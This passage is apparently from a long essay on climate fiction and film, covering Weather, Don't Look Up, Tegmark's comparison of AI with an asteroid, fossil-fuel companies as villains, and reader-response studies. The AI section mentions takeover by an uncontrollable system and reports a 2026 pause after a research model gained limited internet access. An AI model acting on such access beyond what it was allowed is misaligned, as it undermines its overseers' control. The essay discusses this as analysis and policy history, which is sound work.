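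Jenny Offill's *Weather* (2020) deals with this harder case. Lizzie, a librarian in New York, answers letters for a former teacher who has a podcast about climate change. She tells her story in short, often funny paragraphs about her son, her brother's drug problem, the library's visitors and the end of the world. She learns how to make a lamp from a tin of tuna in oil, and comes across the term "milling", which disaster psychologists use for the time people spend wandering about, trying to work out whether something is a disaster.

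Offill writes the book as a kind of undated notebook. She puts the tin of tuna next to the school run without connecting them, so readers have to notice the mismatch themselves. Some will, but others may enjoy the jokes and read on, much as Lizzie moves on from her own alarm. For those readers, the book reproduces the habit of not noticing and does little to disturb it.

The older methods can fail too. A grandmother who remembers snow is useful once, but if she appears in every chapter, readers will start to feel lectured or suspect her of nostalgia. Readers may also adapt to a book as they do to the weather. The first corpse that Lauren sees by the road is shocking, but after a few hundred pages a reader may pay as little attention to the latest one as she does.

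A novel's imagined future can also become familiar to later readers. Butler's first readers had to imagine the California of 2024 and 2025 as a frightening future. In January 2025, fires destroyed thousands of homes around Los Angeles, many of them in Altadena, where Butler is buried. A reader who has kept her windows shut against smoke for several summers may treat the fires in Lauren's diary as background and be surprised only by the price of water.

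## Does a comet stand in well for climate change or for AI?

Adam McKay's satirical film *Don't Look Up* (2021) replaces climate change with a comet on course to hit the Earth. The comet's impact would happen all at once, so people have no time to get used to it as they can to hotter summers. The idea came from the journalist David Sirota, who told McKay it was as if a comet were coming to destroy everyone and no one cared. According to Svoboda's *The phenomenon of 'Don't Look Up' (Part 2)*, the environmentalist Bill McKibben says he first used the comparison in 2001.

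In the film, doctoral student Kate Dibiasky discovers the comet, and her supervisor, Randall Mindy, works out that it will hit in about six months. President Janie Orlean decides to "sit tight and assess". When the two scientists go on a morning show, the hosts make jokes. Orlean later needs to distract voters from a scandal, so she launches rockets to deflect the comet. She calls them back because Peter Isherwell, a technology billionaire and one of her donors, has found trillions of dollars' worth of rare-earth elements in it and wants to break it up and mine the pieces. His machines fail, the comet lands off Chile and nearly everyone dies.

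### What each part stands for

McKay named his company Hyperobject Industries, after Morton's word, but the threat he chose for the film is a single comet with a known date of arrival, visible to the naked eye in the last weeks. Sherman (2021), in *'Don't Look Up' Is the Perfect Satire for Our Current Moment*, describes the premise as a question about whether politicians would act if the danger were as "visible and tactile" as a comet. In the film they don't, which suggests that the problems Morton and Nixon describe are not the main reason for inaction, though McKay decided how his politicians would behave. In a review on his blog, Do the Math, the astronomer Tom Murphy suspects that people would take a real comet far more seriously than they take climate change.

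Murphy points out that the comet has a definite date, is easy to recognise, would destroy everything and resembles past impacts that caused mass extinctions. He thinks present-day threats lack all four features. A comet also either hits or misses, whereas the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Climate Scientists on 'Don't Look Up'* stresses that every tenth of a degree of warming matters.

The six-month deadline also weakens the comparison with climate change. Murphy cites estimates that a real deflection mission would take three to four years to prepare, so a real president with six months' notice could probably have done nothing useful, however quickly she acted. Governments can still reduce the damage from climate change after decades of delay.

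The president is a closer match. When the scientists tell Orlean that they are 99.78% certain of an impact, she proposes calling it 70% and moving on. Politicians who oppose climate policy have likewise made the science sound more doubtful than it is. However, people who want to stop climate change often disagree about what to do, unlike the film's scientists. In Slow Boring's *"Don't Look Up" and the cinema of existential risk*, Matthew Yglesias mentions a coalition of 350 groups that denounced the idea of "net-zero" emissions, and quarrels between people who want solar farms and people who want open land.

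In *Don't Look Up*, a post on the website RealClimate, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2022) wrote that the film's morning show reminded him of some interviewers he has had, who wander off in bizarre directions. Yglesias doubts that the media are the main obstacle. The large American news organisations cover the climate regularly, and he thinks a country where only journalists voted would already have passed big climate laws.

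In her Physics World review, Hiscott compares the billionaire's mining scheme with plans to go on burning fuel and capture the carbon dioxide later. She notes that carbon capture projects store a tiny fraction of the world's emissions and have repeatedly missed their targets. According to Yglesias, McKay is keen on removing carbon from the air and would like a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, so he evidently doesn't think every large technical fix is like the billionaire's.

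### A film about denial

Climate scientists were among the film's warmest defenders. Svoboda counted 59 reviews, 35 of them mostly positive, and reports that a number of scientists and activists said they "felt seen". Peter Kalmus, in the Irish Examiner's *I'm a climate scientist*, called it the most accurate film he had seen about society's failure to respond. He was praising how it shows people ignoring scientists, and that praise would apply whatever the scientists had discovered. The psychologists Sinatra and Hofer, in *'Don't Look Up'*, agree that people ignoring or denying evidence "is the point".

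Schmidt gives a reason why a comet might still work. He argues that the Covid pandemic showed that no scientific warning is beyond politics, because people bring their values to every decision. Many people used to assume that some warnings were exceptions. When a tornado is approaching, for example, everyone wants to survive, so forecasters only have to tell people about it. Disputes like the one over abortion are at the other extreme, because people disagree about values and more science settles little. Schmidt thinks the most important factor is whether leaders take the science seriously.

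Eric Levitz of *New York* magazine thought the film badly misunderstood climate change. But in a passage quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money (2022), he found it all too plausible that looking up at a comet could become a test of party loyalty, at a time when hostility to vaccines had helped push American Covid deaths past 800,000. The pandemic is better evidence for the film's view of politics than anything in the film, and it undermines Murphy's hope that people would respond sensibly to a comet.

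### What the comet leaves out

Nobody in the film caused the comet, as Hiscott pointed out. Common Dreams (2022) complains that this lets the fossil-fuel industry off too lightly, but it also lets off everybody else. The bookkeeper would have had to give something up to stop driving to work, whereas hardly anyone in the film gains from the comet. Dibiasky's parents are a partial exception. In a scene that Skeptical Science singles out, they refuse to let her into the house because they support "the jobs the comet will create". But those jobs are only promised, while an oil worker already has one and may have a mortgage that depends on it.

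Avidly's *A Comet is Not a Metaphor* (2022) argues that a comet hides the cause of climate change. Governments either can stop a comet or can't, and how people live makes no difference. At their last supper in *Don't Look Up*, the characters discuss shop-bought pies and Mindy's habit of grinding his own coffee beans, and he says that they "really did have everything". According to the review, having everything is what causes climate change. Its conclusion that the whole modern way of life is killing us goes too far. Yglesias's solar panels, for example, produce more electricity than his household uses, so he could grind his own coffee without adding much to the problem.

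Yglesias makes a more precise objection. Climate policy requires people to make sacrifices now, largely for the benefit of people in the future and in other countries, so someone can fully understand the science and still refuse. A comet would kill the refusers too, so self-interest ought to be enough to make them act. But McKay's president escapes the comet with other members of the elite on a spaceship, the kind of lifeboat for the rich that Chakrabarty said didn't exist, although an animal kills her when she arrives on another planet.

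The film also gives ordinary people little to do. Crowds cheer for Orlean or for a pop star who sings about the comet, and the activists Dibiasky joins hardly matter to the plot. Nathan J. Robinson, in Current Affairs' *Critics of "Don't Look Up" Are Missing the Entire Point* (2021), argues that the film only appears to despise the public and that its target is the rich, who manipulate how people see one another. That may explain why the public is passive, but it doesn't show anyone how to be less passive.

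Netflix Tudum's *How Does 'Don't Look Up' End?* includes an alternative ending by the meteorologist Eric Holthaus. In his version, an uprising spreads from a restaurant, the astronomers help connect local aid groups in hundreds of cities, and countries including the Marshall Islands, Bolivia and Latvia form a World Comet Council. This is closer to real climate politics, but it would also need many meeting scenes like those in Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future*.

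### What viewers thought afterwards

In a review named after the film *Don't Look Up*, the journalist David Roberts wrote that climate change "resists good art" and that McKay had "cracked the code". But in his newsletter, Volts, he admitted he had no idea whether viewers who hadn't spent years on the subject would notice that the film was about climate change, or might think it was about Covid or nuclear war.

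By 9 January 2022, after little more than two weeks on Netflix, the film had been watched for 322 million hours, which Svoboda divides by its length to get a maximum of 140 million viewings. Two surveys tried to measure its effect on people's opinions, and their results seem at first to disagree.

Merry and Payne, in *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, used a nationally representative American survey of 2,045 people from April and May 2022 to study narrative transportation, the state of being absorbed in a story. Viewers who had been deeply absorbed in the film held stronger pro-environmental attitudes, among both Republicans and Democrats.

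Potential Energy, a climate messaging group, surveyed more than 2,700 people and found that the film divided people. Marshall and Lu report in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?* that support for immediate government action was 1 point higher among Democrats who had watched it, 9 points higher among independents who had, and 15 points lower among Republicans who had.

Some of these differences may be too small to mean much. If the survey included 900 Republicans, 225 of whom had seen the film, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 7.5 points between viewers and non-viewers. If the other groups were the same size, the Democrats' 1-point gap would be well within that range, the independents' 9-point gap just outside it, and the Republicans' 15-point gap well outside it.

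Both surveys could be right, since the film may have impressed a few Republicans and annoyed many more. Merry and Payne's result concerns the most absorbed viewers, and Republicans who felt insulted by the film were probably not among them.

Neither survey can show whether the film changed anyone's mind, because people chose whether to watch it. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 people are worried about the climate, and 60% of the worried half watch the film but only 20% of the others do. The audience is then 300 worried people and 100 unworried ones, so 75% of viewers are worried, compared with 33% of non-viewers. This 42-point gap would appear even if the film persuaded nobody. Comparing viewers by how absorbed they were has the same problem, because people who were already very worried about the climate are more likely to be gripped.

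The Republican result is harder to explain this way. One would expect Republicans who chose a film by well-known climate campaigners to be more concerned than other Republicans, not less. A backlash is therefore plausible, but some Republicans may have watched because they expected the film to annoy them. To separate the film's effect from viewers' existing opinions, researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch it or not, as some have done with other climate stories.

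### The asteroid that people are building

Slate's *If You Think "Don't Look Up" Is Just an Allegory* argues that the film is about how unprepared people are for any threat to humanity's survival. McKay's film allows this reading. Murphy notes that the president's staff list the dangers they have already dismissed, including "rogue AI".

The physicist Max Tegmark compares AI to an approaching asteroid in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). He asks readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave the asteroid at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least that chance, and says the response has been denial, mockery and resignation. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, had just published an open letter urging AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than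 GPT-4.

In most of the essay, Tegmark rewrites popular replies to this worry as remarks about an asteroid. "There is no asteroid" stands for the belief that machines can never match human minds. "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" stands for the fear that a pause would let China win the race. Tegmark thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could destroy people without hating them. Humans drove the West African black rhino extinct because they were cleverer and wanted to use its land and horns for their own purposes.

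A comet is a strained comparison for AI because it has no plans. It's also much easier to check, since any astronomer with a good telescope can measure its position and recalculate its path, but nobody can do this for a machine that hasn't been built. In *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* (Pogue, 2015), Tegmark said that the things people feared from AI didn't exist yet and might be 20, 50 or 100 years away. By 2023 he thought superintelligence was a nearer-term problem than climate change. Mindy never has to move the date of the comet's impact by decades, but Tegmark had good reason to change his estimate because AI had improved so quickly.

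The probabilities also differ in kind. McKay's astronomers are almost certain that the comet will hit, while Tegmark sensibly uses an asteroid with a 10% chance of impact. Astronomers tracking a real asteroid would revise that figure towards 0% or 100%, because the asteroid is either on course for the Earth or it isn't. The figure for AI comes from researchers' personal judgements, and half of them gave a lower one. The risk from AI also depends on what companies and governments do next, so there is no fixed path to measure.

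The main difference between a comet and AI is that people are building AI deliberately, because they want what it can do. Tegmark likens this motive to the argument "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable", which Isherwell makes in the film. Tegmark accepts that a superintelligence could help end disease and poverty if its goals matched ours. But leaving a comet's minerals in space makes nobody worse off than before, while stopping AI could make some patients wait longer for a cure. Unlike the film's miners, people who oppose a pause can also point to benefits that AI already provides.

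Preventing each disaster would also take a different kind of cooperation. One successful rocket would save everyone from the comet, and when the Americans abandon their mission, Russia, India and China try to launch another. Cutting emissions helps more as more countries join in. A pause in AI can fail if one capable company carries on, which is why Tegmark writes that "no player can pause alone".

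The comet fits one AI risk fairly well, a sudden takeover by a system that people can't control. A takeover would be a single event that threatened rich and poor alike, and specialists would have warned of it. The comet doesn't fit gradual disempowerment, in which a town council, for example, keeps passing the budgets its AI system drafts and no visible threat ever appears. Tegmark mentions "human enfeeblement" and the concentration of power in his essay, but he lists them among the side effects that will stop mattering if superintelligence kills everyone.

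### Are people still not looking up?

Tegmark's complaint that people were ignoring the danger was fairer in 2023, when neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had agreed to the pause he wanted, than it is now. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It paused alone, though for less than two weeks. It now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, a precaution Tegmark had accused the industry of neglecting.

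Governments have begun to respond as well. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, one still a discussion draft, that would each let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

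None of this shows that the response is adequate. In *Don't Look Up*, the president eventually takes the comet seriously enough to launch her rockets, but she calls off the mission when somebody offers her a more profitable plan.

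## What changes when fossil-fuel companies are cast as the villains?

Many campaigners, historians and lawyers think that climate change, unlike the comet in *Don't Look Up*, has culprits. They argue that a fairly small number of fossil-fuel companies knew what their products would do, told the public that nobody could be sure, and so delayed laws that would have cut their sales. This account gives a writer characters who make a choice and hide its consequences, which a story about an ordinary person's commute doesn't.

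### What Exxon's scientists predicted

In 2015 journalists uncovered memos showing that Exxon's scientists had been warning its executives about global warming since the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers from Exxon and from ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999. They found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with the warming that followed.

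A projection passed if the uncertainties could explain its difference from the observed trend. Ten of the 16 passed, rising to 12 when the researchers allowed for differences between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and the real ones. Counting each graph or table once, instead of each projection, gives up to 10 passes out of 12, so the paper reports that 63% to 83% were accurate. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming a decade, about what academic and government scientists expected.

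The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than assuming no warming. The average was 67%. The projections that James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

One of Exxon's graphs, which scored 82%, comes from a 1982 briefing that circulated widely among the company's managers and was marked as proprietary and for company use only. In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists didn't understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions".

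The company had not hidden a discovery, though, since five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers, and academics had worked on most of the company's own models. Its leaders are accused of speaking in public as if none of this work existed. Supran and colleagues are not neutral either. Two of them had given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies, and according to the paper's university record, they had a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund. The Rockefeller fortune came from Standard Oil, ExxonMobil's ancestor. Their sympathies might affect which of Raymond's remarks they quote, but not the recorded temperatures.

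### Organised doubt

Naomi Oreskes, one of the three, had already written *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) with another historian, Erik Conway. The book traces how a few prominent American scientists, some with ties to the tobacco industry, disputed the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and then global warming. These scientists didn't need to win the argument, because politicians could put off acting for as long as the question seemed open.

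In 1998, a few months after governments agreed to limit greenhouse gases under the Kyoto Protocol, oil companies and conservative groups drafted a plan for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. According to Good Energy's *The Villain's Backstory*, the plan declared that "victory will be achieved" when ordinary citizens and the media "understand" the uncertainties of climate science (the quotation marks around "understand" are in the plan itself). Nosek's *Greenhouse Gaslighting* reports that the drafters also meant to send teaching materials to schools.

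Other campaigns turned attention to the customer. BP popularised the "carbon footprint" in the mid-2000s. *Guilt and Shame in U.S. Climate Change Communication* (Jacquet, 2017) describes advertisements that Chevron put up around public transport stops in Washington in October 2008, which showed wholesome faces with captions such as "I will unplug…". The bookkeeper could have read one on her way to work and concluded that she was the problem.

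It is less clear how much the doubt achieved. Good Energy's history describes the 1998 plan, then declares "Victory was achieved" and adds that Kyoto was not ratified. The treaty did take effect in 2005, but without the United States. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against joining any such treaty that exempted developing countries, months before the plan was drafted. Chuck Hagel, one of the two senators who sponsored that resolution, later told the makers of Arizona PBS's documentary series *The Power of Big Oil* (2022), "yes, I was misled". His admission suggests that the industry did influence Congress, but through lobbying that came before the 1998 plan.

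### Thirty-two companies

InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* traces emissions to the world's largest producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. In 2024, 32 companies accounted for more than half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement. The number was 36 a year earlier, as Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* notes, and 38 five years earlier.

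Nearly 90% of the emissions in the database come from customers burning the fuel, so blaming producers instead of drivers mostly reassigns the same emissions. The bookkeeper's eighty tonnes, for example, also count towards this total, under whichever companies pumped her oil.

The ranking also differs from the usual cast of oil-company dramas. The top ten producers are all wholly or mostly state-owned, led by Saudi Aramco with 4.3% of the world's total and Coal India with 3.9%. ExxonMobil comes thirteenth, with 1.6%. Investor-owned companies together account for 23.7%, less than half the share of state-owned ones.

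The fuel ExxonMobil has produced over its history has released about 52 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as 650 million people would emit by commuting for forty years. At 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, that accounts for about 0.02°C of the total 1.37°C. Without ExxonMobil, nearly all of this warming would still have happened, even if nobody else had sold the oil instead.

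The case against ExxonMobil depends more on what its executives said than on what it sold, because a successful campaign to cast doubt on climate science would have protected every other producer's sales too. This leaves a dramatist with an awkward choice between the American companies whose deception is best documented and the state enterprises, many of them in Asia and the Middle East, that account for most of today's emissions.

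### Advice to screenwriters

Good Energy, the consultancy behind the Climate Reality Check, released a playbook for screenwriters in 2022 after consulting more than 100 film and television writers. The Academy's *Good Energy Releases Playbook for How Hollywood Can Better Portray Climate* cites a study of 37,453 scripts from 2016 to 2020, of which only 2.8% contained key climate terms.

The playbook presents the industry's history as a villain's origin story. The climate journalist Amy Westervelt begins it with the oil men who hired the first public relations experts and ends it with politicians blocking climate laws. Nosek lists the industry's tactics, such as paying for sceptical research and organising fake grassroots rallies, so that writers can "subvert and confront" them. In a sample plot for the political drama *Scandal*, on Good Energy's front page, the heroine wants to protect a young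 Indigenous activist from death threats, but the activist has found out that the president's donors fund oil pipelines.

That plot would work for viewers who knew nothing about carbon dioxide, because it is a scandal about donors, a kind of story the series' writers already knew how to tell. Script Magazine's *Who Needs Bad Guys When You Have Climate Villains?* goes further and offers stock characters, including a lobbyist who sows doubt about climate science and does woodworking, and a "spin doctor" with an office in the city and excellent décor. A writer can quickly put such characters into a thriller, but with little rewriting they would also fit a story about a tobacco company.

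### The man who tried to stop Kyoto

The narrator of *Kyoto*, a play by Joe Murphy and Joe Robertson, is a real lobbyist, Don Pearlman, a lawyer who had served in the Reagan administration. The Royal Shakespeare Company first staged the play in 2024, and it reached New York in November 2025. Oil companies approach Pearlman in the 1990s, according to Theater Pizzazz's *Kyoto Is Political Theatre of the First Rank*. He then goes to one United Nations conference after another to prevent an agreement.

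Pearlman provides much of what Bergthaller and others find missing from stories about the climate. He decides to take a job, and his aim is the opposite of that of the diplomats who want a treaty, so every meeting is a confrontation. Kim Stanley Robinson had to invent a ministry and a bomb to make climate negotiations this tense. The story also has a specific place and date, the Kyoto conference centre on 11 December 1997.

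Making Pearlman the narrator is a clever choice, because he can explain procedure while trying to win the audience over. New York Stage Review (2025) describes him as humorous and relatable until he turns out to be the villain. He also warns that, although the story is true, the writers have invented some scenes and characters. TheWrap's *‘Kyoto’ Off Broadway Review* criticises the play for including so many facts that the story is told more than dramatised. The play brings in a government as well as companies, since Pearlman ends up working for Saudi Arabia too, according to New York Theatre Guide's *Kyoto Off Broadway Review*.

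But this plot's ending, though true to history, could mislead an audience into thinking that the hard part was defeating one man. Pearlman lost when the delegates adopted the treaty, yet the world's fossil-fuel emissions still reached a record 38.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024.

The documentary series *Black Gold* has a scene even better suited to drama. According to Sierra Club's *Darren Aronofsky’s Climate Series “Black Gold” Exposes ExxonMobil Cover-Up*, the Exxon scientist James Black told a group of powerful oil executives in July 1977 that burning fossil fuels would probably warm the planet. They listened patiently and left. However, Black's projection from that year overestimated the warming and was the least accurate of the 16 that Supran and colleagues tested. The better evidence came in the less dramatic briefings of the 1980s. More such scenes may follow, since Climate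 Spring is advising on a television drama based on *The Petroleum Papers*, Geoff Dembicki's book about how oil companies blocked climate action.

### An invented oilman and a real pipeline

Alejandro González Iñárritu's *Digger*, a satire released in October 2026, stars Tom Cruise as Digger Rockwell, a Texan oil tycoon whose drilling breaks off an ice shelf and sends it towards Scandinavia, where it could kill millions. This makes Rockwell much more like the mill owner than like any real oil executive. Real oil companies do most of their damage to the climate by selling oil that customers use as intended. Iñárritu replaces those sales with an accident, so the story leaves out the customers' part in the damage.

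Rockwell's speech brings the customer back into the story. Before a council resembling the United Nations, he defends drilling and attacks the hypocrisy of modern society. Sight and Sound's *Digger review* (2026) compares this to the "Greed is good" speech in *Wall Street* and calls it Cruise's most barnstorming moment. Rockwell has a point, because his listeners presumably came by plane or car. A villain who is partly right can show some of the customer's responsibility, which the accident left out, but he may also persuade viewers that everyone is equally guilty.

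Critics disagreed about whom the film was attacking. The political commentator Thom Hartmann (2026), in *Tom Cruise's Digger Exposes the Climate Fools*, saw it as exposing fossil-fuel billionaires who hid the truth and then blamed ordinary Americans. Little White Lies' *Digger review* called it a satire with "no meaningful target", and Goldberg (2026), in *‘Digger’ Devolves into Smug, Sanctimonious Satire*, complained that it lacked specificity. Because the film's tycoon is invented, viewers can't check what he says against real memos.

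*How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2022) is a heist film about a group of young people who plant homemade bombs on an oil pipeline in Texas. It is based on a non-fiction book by Andreas Malm, who had objected to blaming "humanity" for climate change. One of the group has leukaemia, which she blames on growing up near a refinery. The film has no tycoon, and the group's target is the pipeline, which they can reach and attack on a particular night. But they hope to do damage by making oil more expensive, so their plan works only if drivers like the bookkeeper have to pay more.

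### The case against a villain

The Breakthrough Institute's *There Are No Villains in Climate Change* (2023) makes the fullest argument against casting fossil-fuel companies as villains. Governments hold about 80% of the world's oil reserves. In 2019, countries outside the OECD, most of them poor or middle-income, used 302 exajoules of energy from fossil fuels, compared with 187 in the OECD. Fossil fuels also had few affordable alternatives for a long time, and punishing Exxon in 1990 would not have made solar panels cheap. Wind power cost about $200 a megawatt-hour in 1990 and $50 by 2023, while solar power fell from nearly $400 to $70 after 2010.

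The last argument is weaker than the others. Panels became cheap partly because governments paid for research and subsidised early buyers, and they might have started sooner if fewer politicians had thought the science was unsettled. The institute accepts that low-carbon technology could have developed earlier and faster. It also quotes two political scientists who found little evidence that the denial campaign reached the public directly, but thought it may well have influenced Republican politicians, who had the votes to block a law.

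Still, a story that ends with an oil company's defeat leaves out its customers' need for another way to get to work. If ExxonMobil closed tomorrow, many of them would buy from another producer. Few thrillers continue after the villain is imprisoned, but a novelist could use this continuing demand for oil as a second act.

### Does blame persuade people?

Supporters of casting companies as villains think anger is useful. *Emotional framing in online environmental activism* cites research that anger over a shared injustice strongly motivates collective action, whereas cheerful messages can make people passive. In interviews for *A wise person plants a tree*, Poles expressed rage at politicians and corporations, and one said that the climate crisis "has its fathers". But people who are already this angry don't need a film to tell them whom to blame, and the interviews can't show whether anger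 led anyone to do more.

Experiments on blame are less encouraging. In one, 113 people read messages that blamed either consumers or manufacturers for plastic waste. Those who read the message blaming consumers were less supportive of rules to hold consumers accountable, perhaps because they resented the accusation. Blaming manufacturers did not significantly change support for regulating them. But if half the participants saw each message, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a modest one.

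*The role of chronological age in climate change attitudes* describes an experiment that varied which age group a message blamed for climate change. The researchers expected that blaming older people would make participants more worried and more willing to act, but it had no effect on either. A generation is a vaguer target than a company, so this result doesn't rule out an effect from blaming a company such as Exxon.

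Dislike of big business can work against climate policy. In a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample, support for regulation fell among people who read that large firms would adapt easily to climate rules while small firms struggled. A screenwriter who teaches viewers to distrust large corporations can't be sure whether they will support a carbon tax.

Party loyalty complicates this further. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse (2025)* sorts climate news by the kind of story it tells, including one in which profit-driven companies are the villains and another in which the villains are the people who want to regulate them. Conservative viewers may already have the second story in mind. In an experiment with 1,203 people in the rural American West, calling a set of climate measures "the Green New Deal", a name associated with Democrats, cut support by 9.1 percentage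 points. McCright (2020) found that messages denying climate change influenced conservatives more than moderates or liberals, so the viewers most likely to be annoyed by an oil-company villain may also be those most influenced by the industry's efforts to spread doubt.

These experiments suggest that blame is an unreliable way to win support for a policy. But they tested short messages, not dramas about an oil company, and an audience watches Pearlman for two hours.

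### Which parts have culprits

The deception has culprits in the ordinary sense. Identifiable people wrote the 1998 plan and signed Raymond's letter, and they could have done otherwise. Responsibility for production is shared more widely, among executives, ministers who run state companies and voters who like cheap petrol, but someone still approves each new oil field. Most of the burning of fossil fuels has no culprit of this kind, and neither do the emissions from before anyone understood the danger, such as the smoke from the cotton mills of the 1830s.

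Connecting a company with a particular disaster is even harder, though scientists are getting better at it. InfluenceMap cites 2025 research that found the emissions traced to any one of the 14 largest producers were enough to make possible more than 50 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible. The Peruvian farmer Saúl Luciano Lliuya sued the German energy company RWE over the danger that melting glaciers posed to his community. In May 2025 the judges accepted that a company could in principle be liable for harm of this kind, but dismissed his claim because they thought a flood was too unlikely to reach his house.

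## Does climate fiction change what readers and viewers believe or do?

For a long time, literary critics relied mainly on their own reading of the books to judge how climate fiction affects what audiences think and do. In 2018 Schneider-Mayerson could find only one study that had tested how environmental fiction influences its readers. He called for more such studies, under the name "empirical ecocriticism". Ecocriticism is the branch of literary study that deals with nature and the environment, and the empirical kind uses surveys, interviews and experiments to find out how audiences respond.

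In *Empirical Ecocriticism* (2023), Schneider-Mayerson, Weik von Mossner and colleagues blame two groups of scholars for the lack of evidence. They argue that critics rarely test their claims about how environmental stories work, and that the social scientists who test stories tend to neglect voice, style and genre. The second complaint seems fair, since researchers wrote the stories themselves in some of the main experiments.

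Much of this research relies on the idea of narrative transportation. According to *How Does Fiction Reading Influence Empathy?*, a transported reader is so absorbed that she loses track of time and stops noticing the room around her. Researchers think absorption makes people easier to persuade, partly because they raise fewer objections while following the plot. They measure absorption by asking how far people agree with statements such as "I could picture myself in the scene of the events described". People with high scores often agree more with the story's message, but that needn't mean the story persuaded them. The same is true of Merry and Payne's survey on *Don't Look Up*.

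### Who reads climate novels

In September 2016 Schneider-Mayerson surveyed 161 Americans who had read one of nineteen works he had selected. He found them through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website that pays people for small tasks, and asked them to describe the plot in their own words to show that they knew the book. He also asked 205 randomly chosen users of the site the background questions.

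The readers were younger, with 62% aged 18 to 34, compared with 39% of the other users. Half called themselves liberal or very liberal, compared with 40% of the others, and 72% worried about climate change at least a fair amount, compared with 57%. Reading the books may have made some of them more worried, but it can't explain the age difference. The back covers of most of these novels also mention climate change, so people who doubt it can easily avoid them.

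Conservatives who read a climate fiction novel often dismissed it. A woman in Missouri read *The Healer*, a crime novel set in a collapsing Helsinki, with her book club. She thought it "went over the top", and it confirmed her low opinion of politicians who talk about climate change.

The novels upset many readers. When Schneider-Mayerson asked how the book had made them feel, only 26% of the answers were even slightly positive. Readers wrote that they felt "helpless and angry" or "incredibly sad". A manager in New York who had lived through Hurricane Sandy found *Odds Against Tomorrow* compelling, but it made her think the problem was so big that "we may not be able to solve it".

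The actions readers took after finishing a climate novel were often trivial. A teacher in Texas reported that *Flight Behavior* had made her reconsider her values and priorities, and that her household had started using recyclable shopping bags. In January 2018 Schneider-Mayerson asked 86 readers of Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Water Knife*, a thriller about drought in the American Southwest, to rank actions against climate change by effectiveness. They ranked recycling first, well ahead of flying less. A control group of 183 people gave similar rankings, so reading the novel doesn't seem to have changed people's understanding of which actions matter.

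Bacigalupi wanted readers of *The Water Knife* to sympathise with climate migrants, and many did. But the novel also made at least one reader afraid of people without clean water, which Bacigalupi presumably didn't intend. In *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson quotes a cashier in Pennsylvania, who described himself as very liberal, saying "That thought frightens me" after imagining what such people would do to him to get his water.

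More hopefully, 48% of the readers in the 2016 survey had talked about the book with friends or family. Many Americans rarely discuss global warming even when it interests them. Experiments in which people read a story alone and then fill in a questionnaire can't detect any effects of such conversations.

### How long the effect lasts

Like the surveys on *Don't Look Up*, this survey can't separate the effect of a book from what its readers already thought. In 2020 Schneider-Mayerson and five colleagues ran an experiment that randomly assigned stories to 1,671 Americans. Grist's *With the world on fire* notes that these were people interested in reading fiction. They also belonged to the "Concerned" or "Cautious" groups in a Yale classification of American opinion on global warming, so the experiment left out the most alarmed and the firmest sceptics.

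One group read Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", set in a future of permanent drought. Another read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a realist story set in the present about people who avoid facing climate change. The control group read a David Foster Wallace story unrelated to the climate.

Both climate stories made readers more worried and more likely to think that global warming would harm them personally, harm future generations, and cause more natural disasters and poverty. Schneider-Mayerson describes the effects as small to medium. He was somewhat surprised that the two stories worked about equally well. Readers worried about as much after the story of a future drought as after the one set in the present, although Ghosh had feared that disasters set in the future let people avoid the disaster around them.

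Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate Fiction* reports that the differences were no longer statistically significant a month later. The stories may still have had an effect too small for the study to detect, but most of their effect had clearly faded.

Television may do better, or researchers may have checked sooner. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* describes a randomised trial, with 1,014 people, of a climate-focused episode of the political drama *Madam Secretary*. The researchers measured people's beliefs and attitudes before viewing, immediately afterwards, and again three to five and seven to ten days later. The episode strengthened several of these beliefs and attitudes, and the gains tended to shrink but often lasted until the final measurement.

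In the episode, a "super typhoon" threatens the island nation of Nauru, and the American secretary of state has to evacuate and resettle its entire population. *Small Screen, Big Impact*, a summary by Tiwathia, Thulin and colleagues for the environmental group Rare, reports that viewers became more worried about climate change and more supportive of government action. It also reports shifts in attitudes to climate justice, which are usually hard to change. It describes many of the gains as lasting "even two weeks", but the actual period was seven to ten days.

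The two results are compatible, since an effect can survive for ten days and be gone after thirty.

### A man eats a vegan lunch

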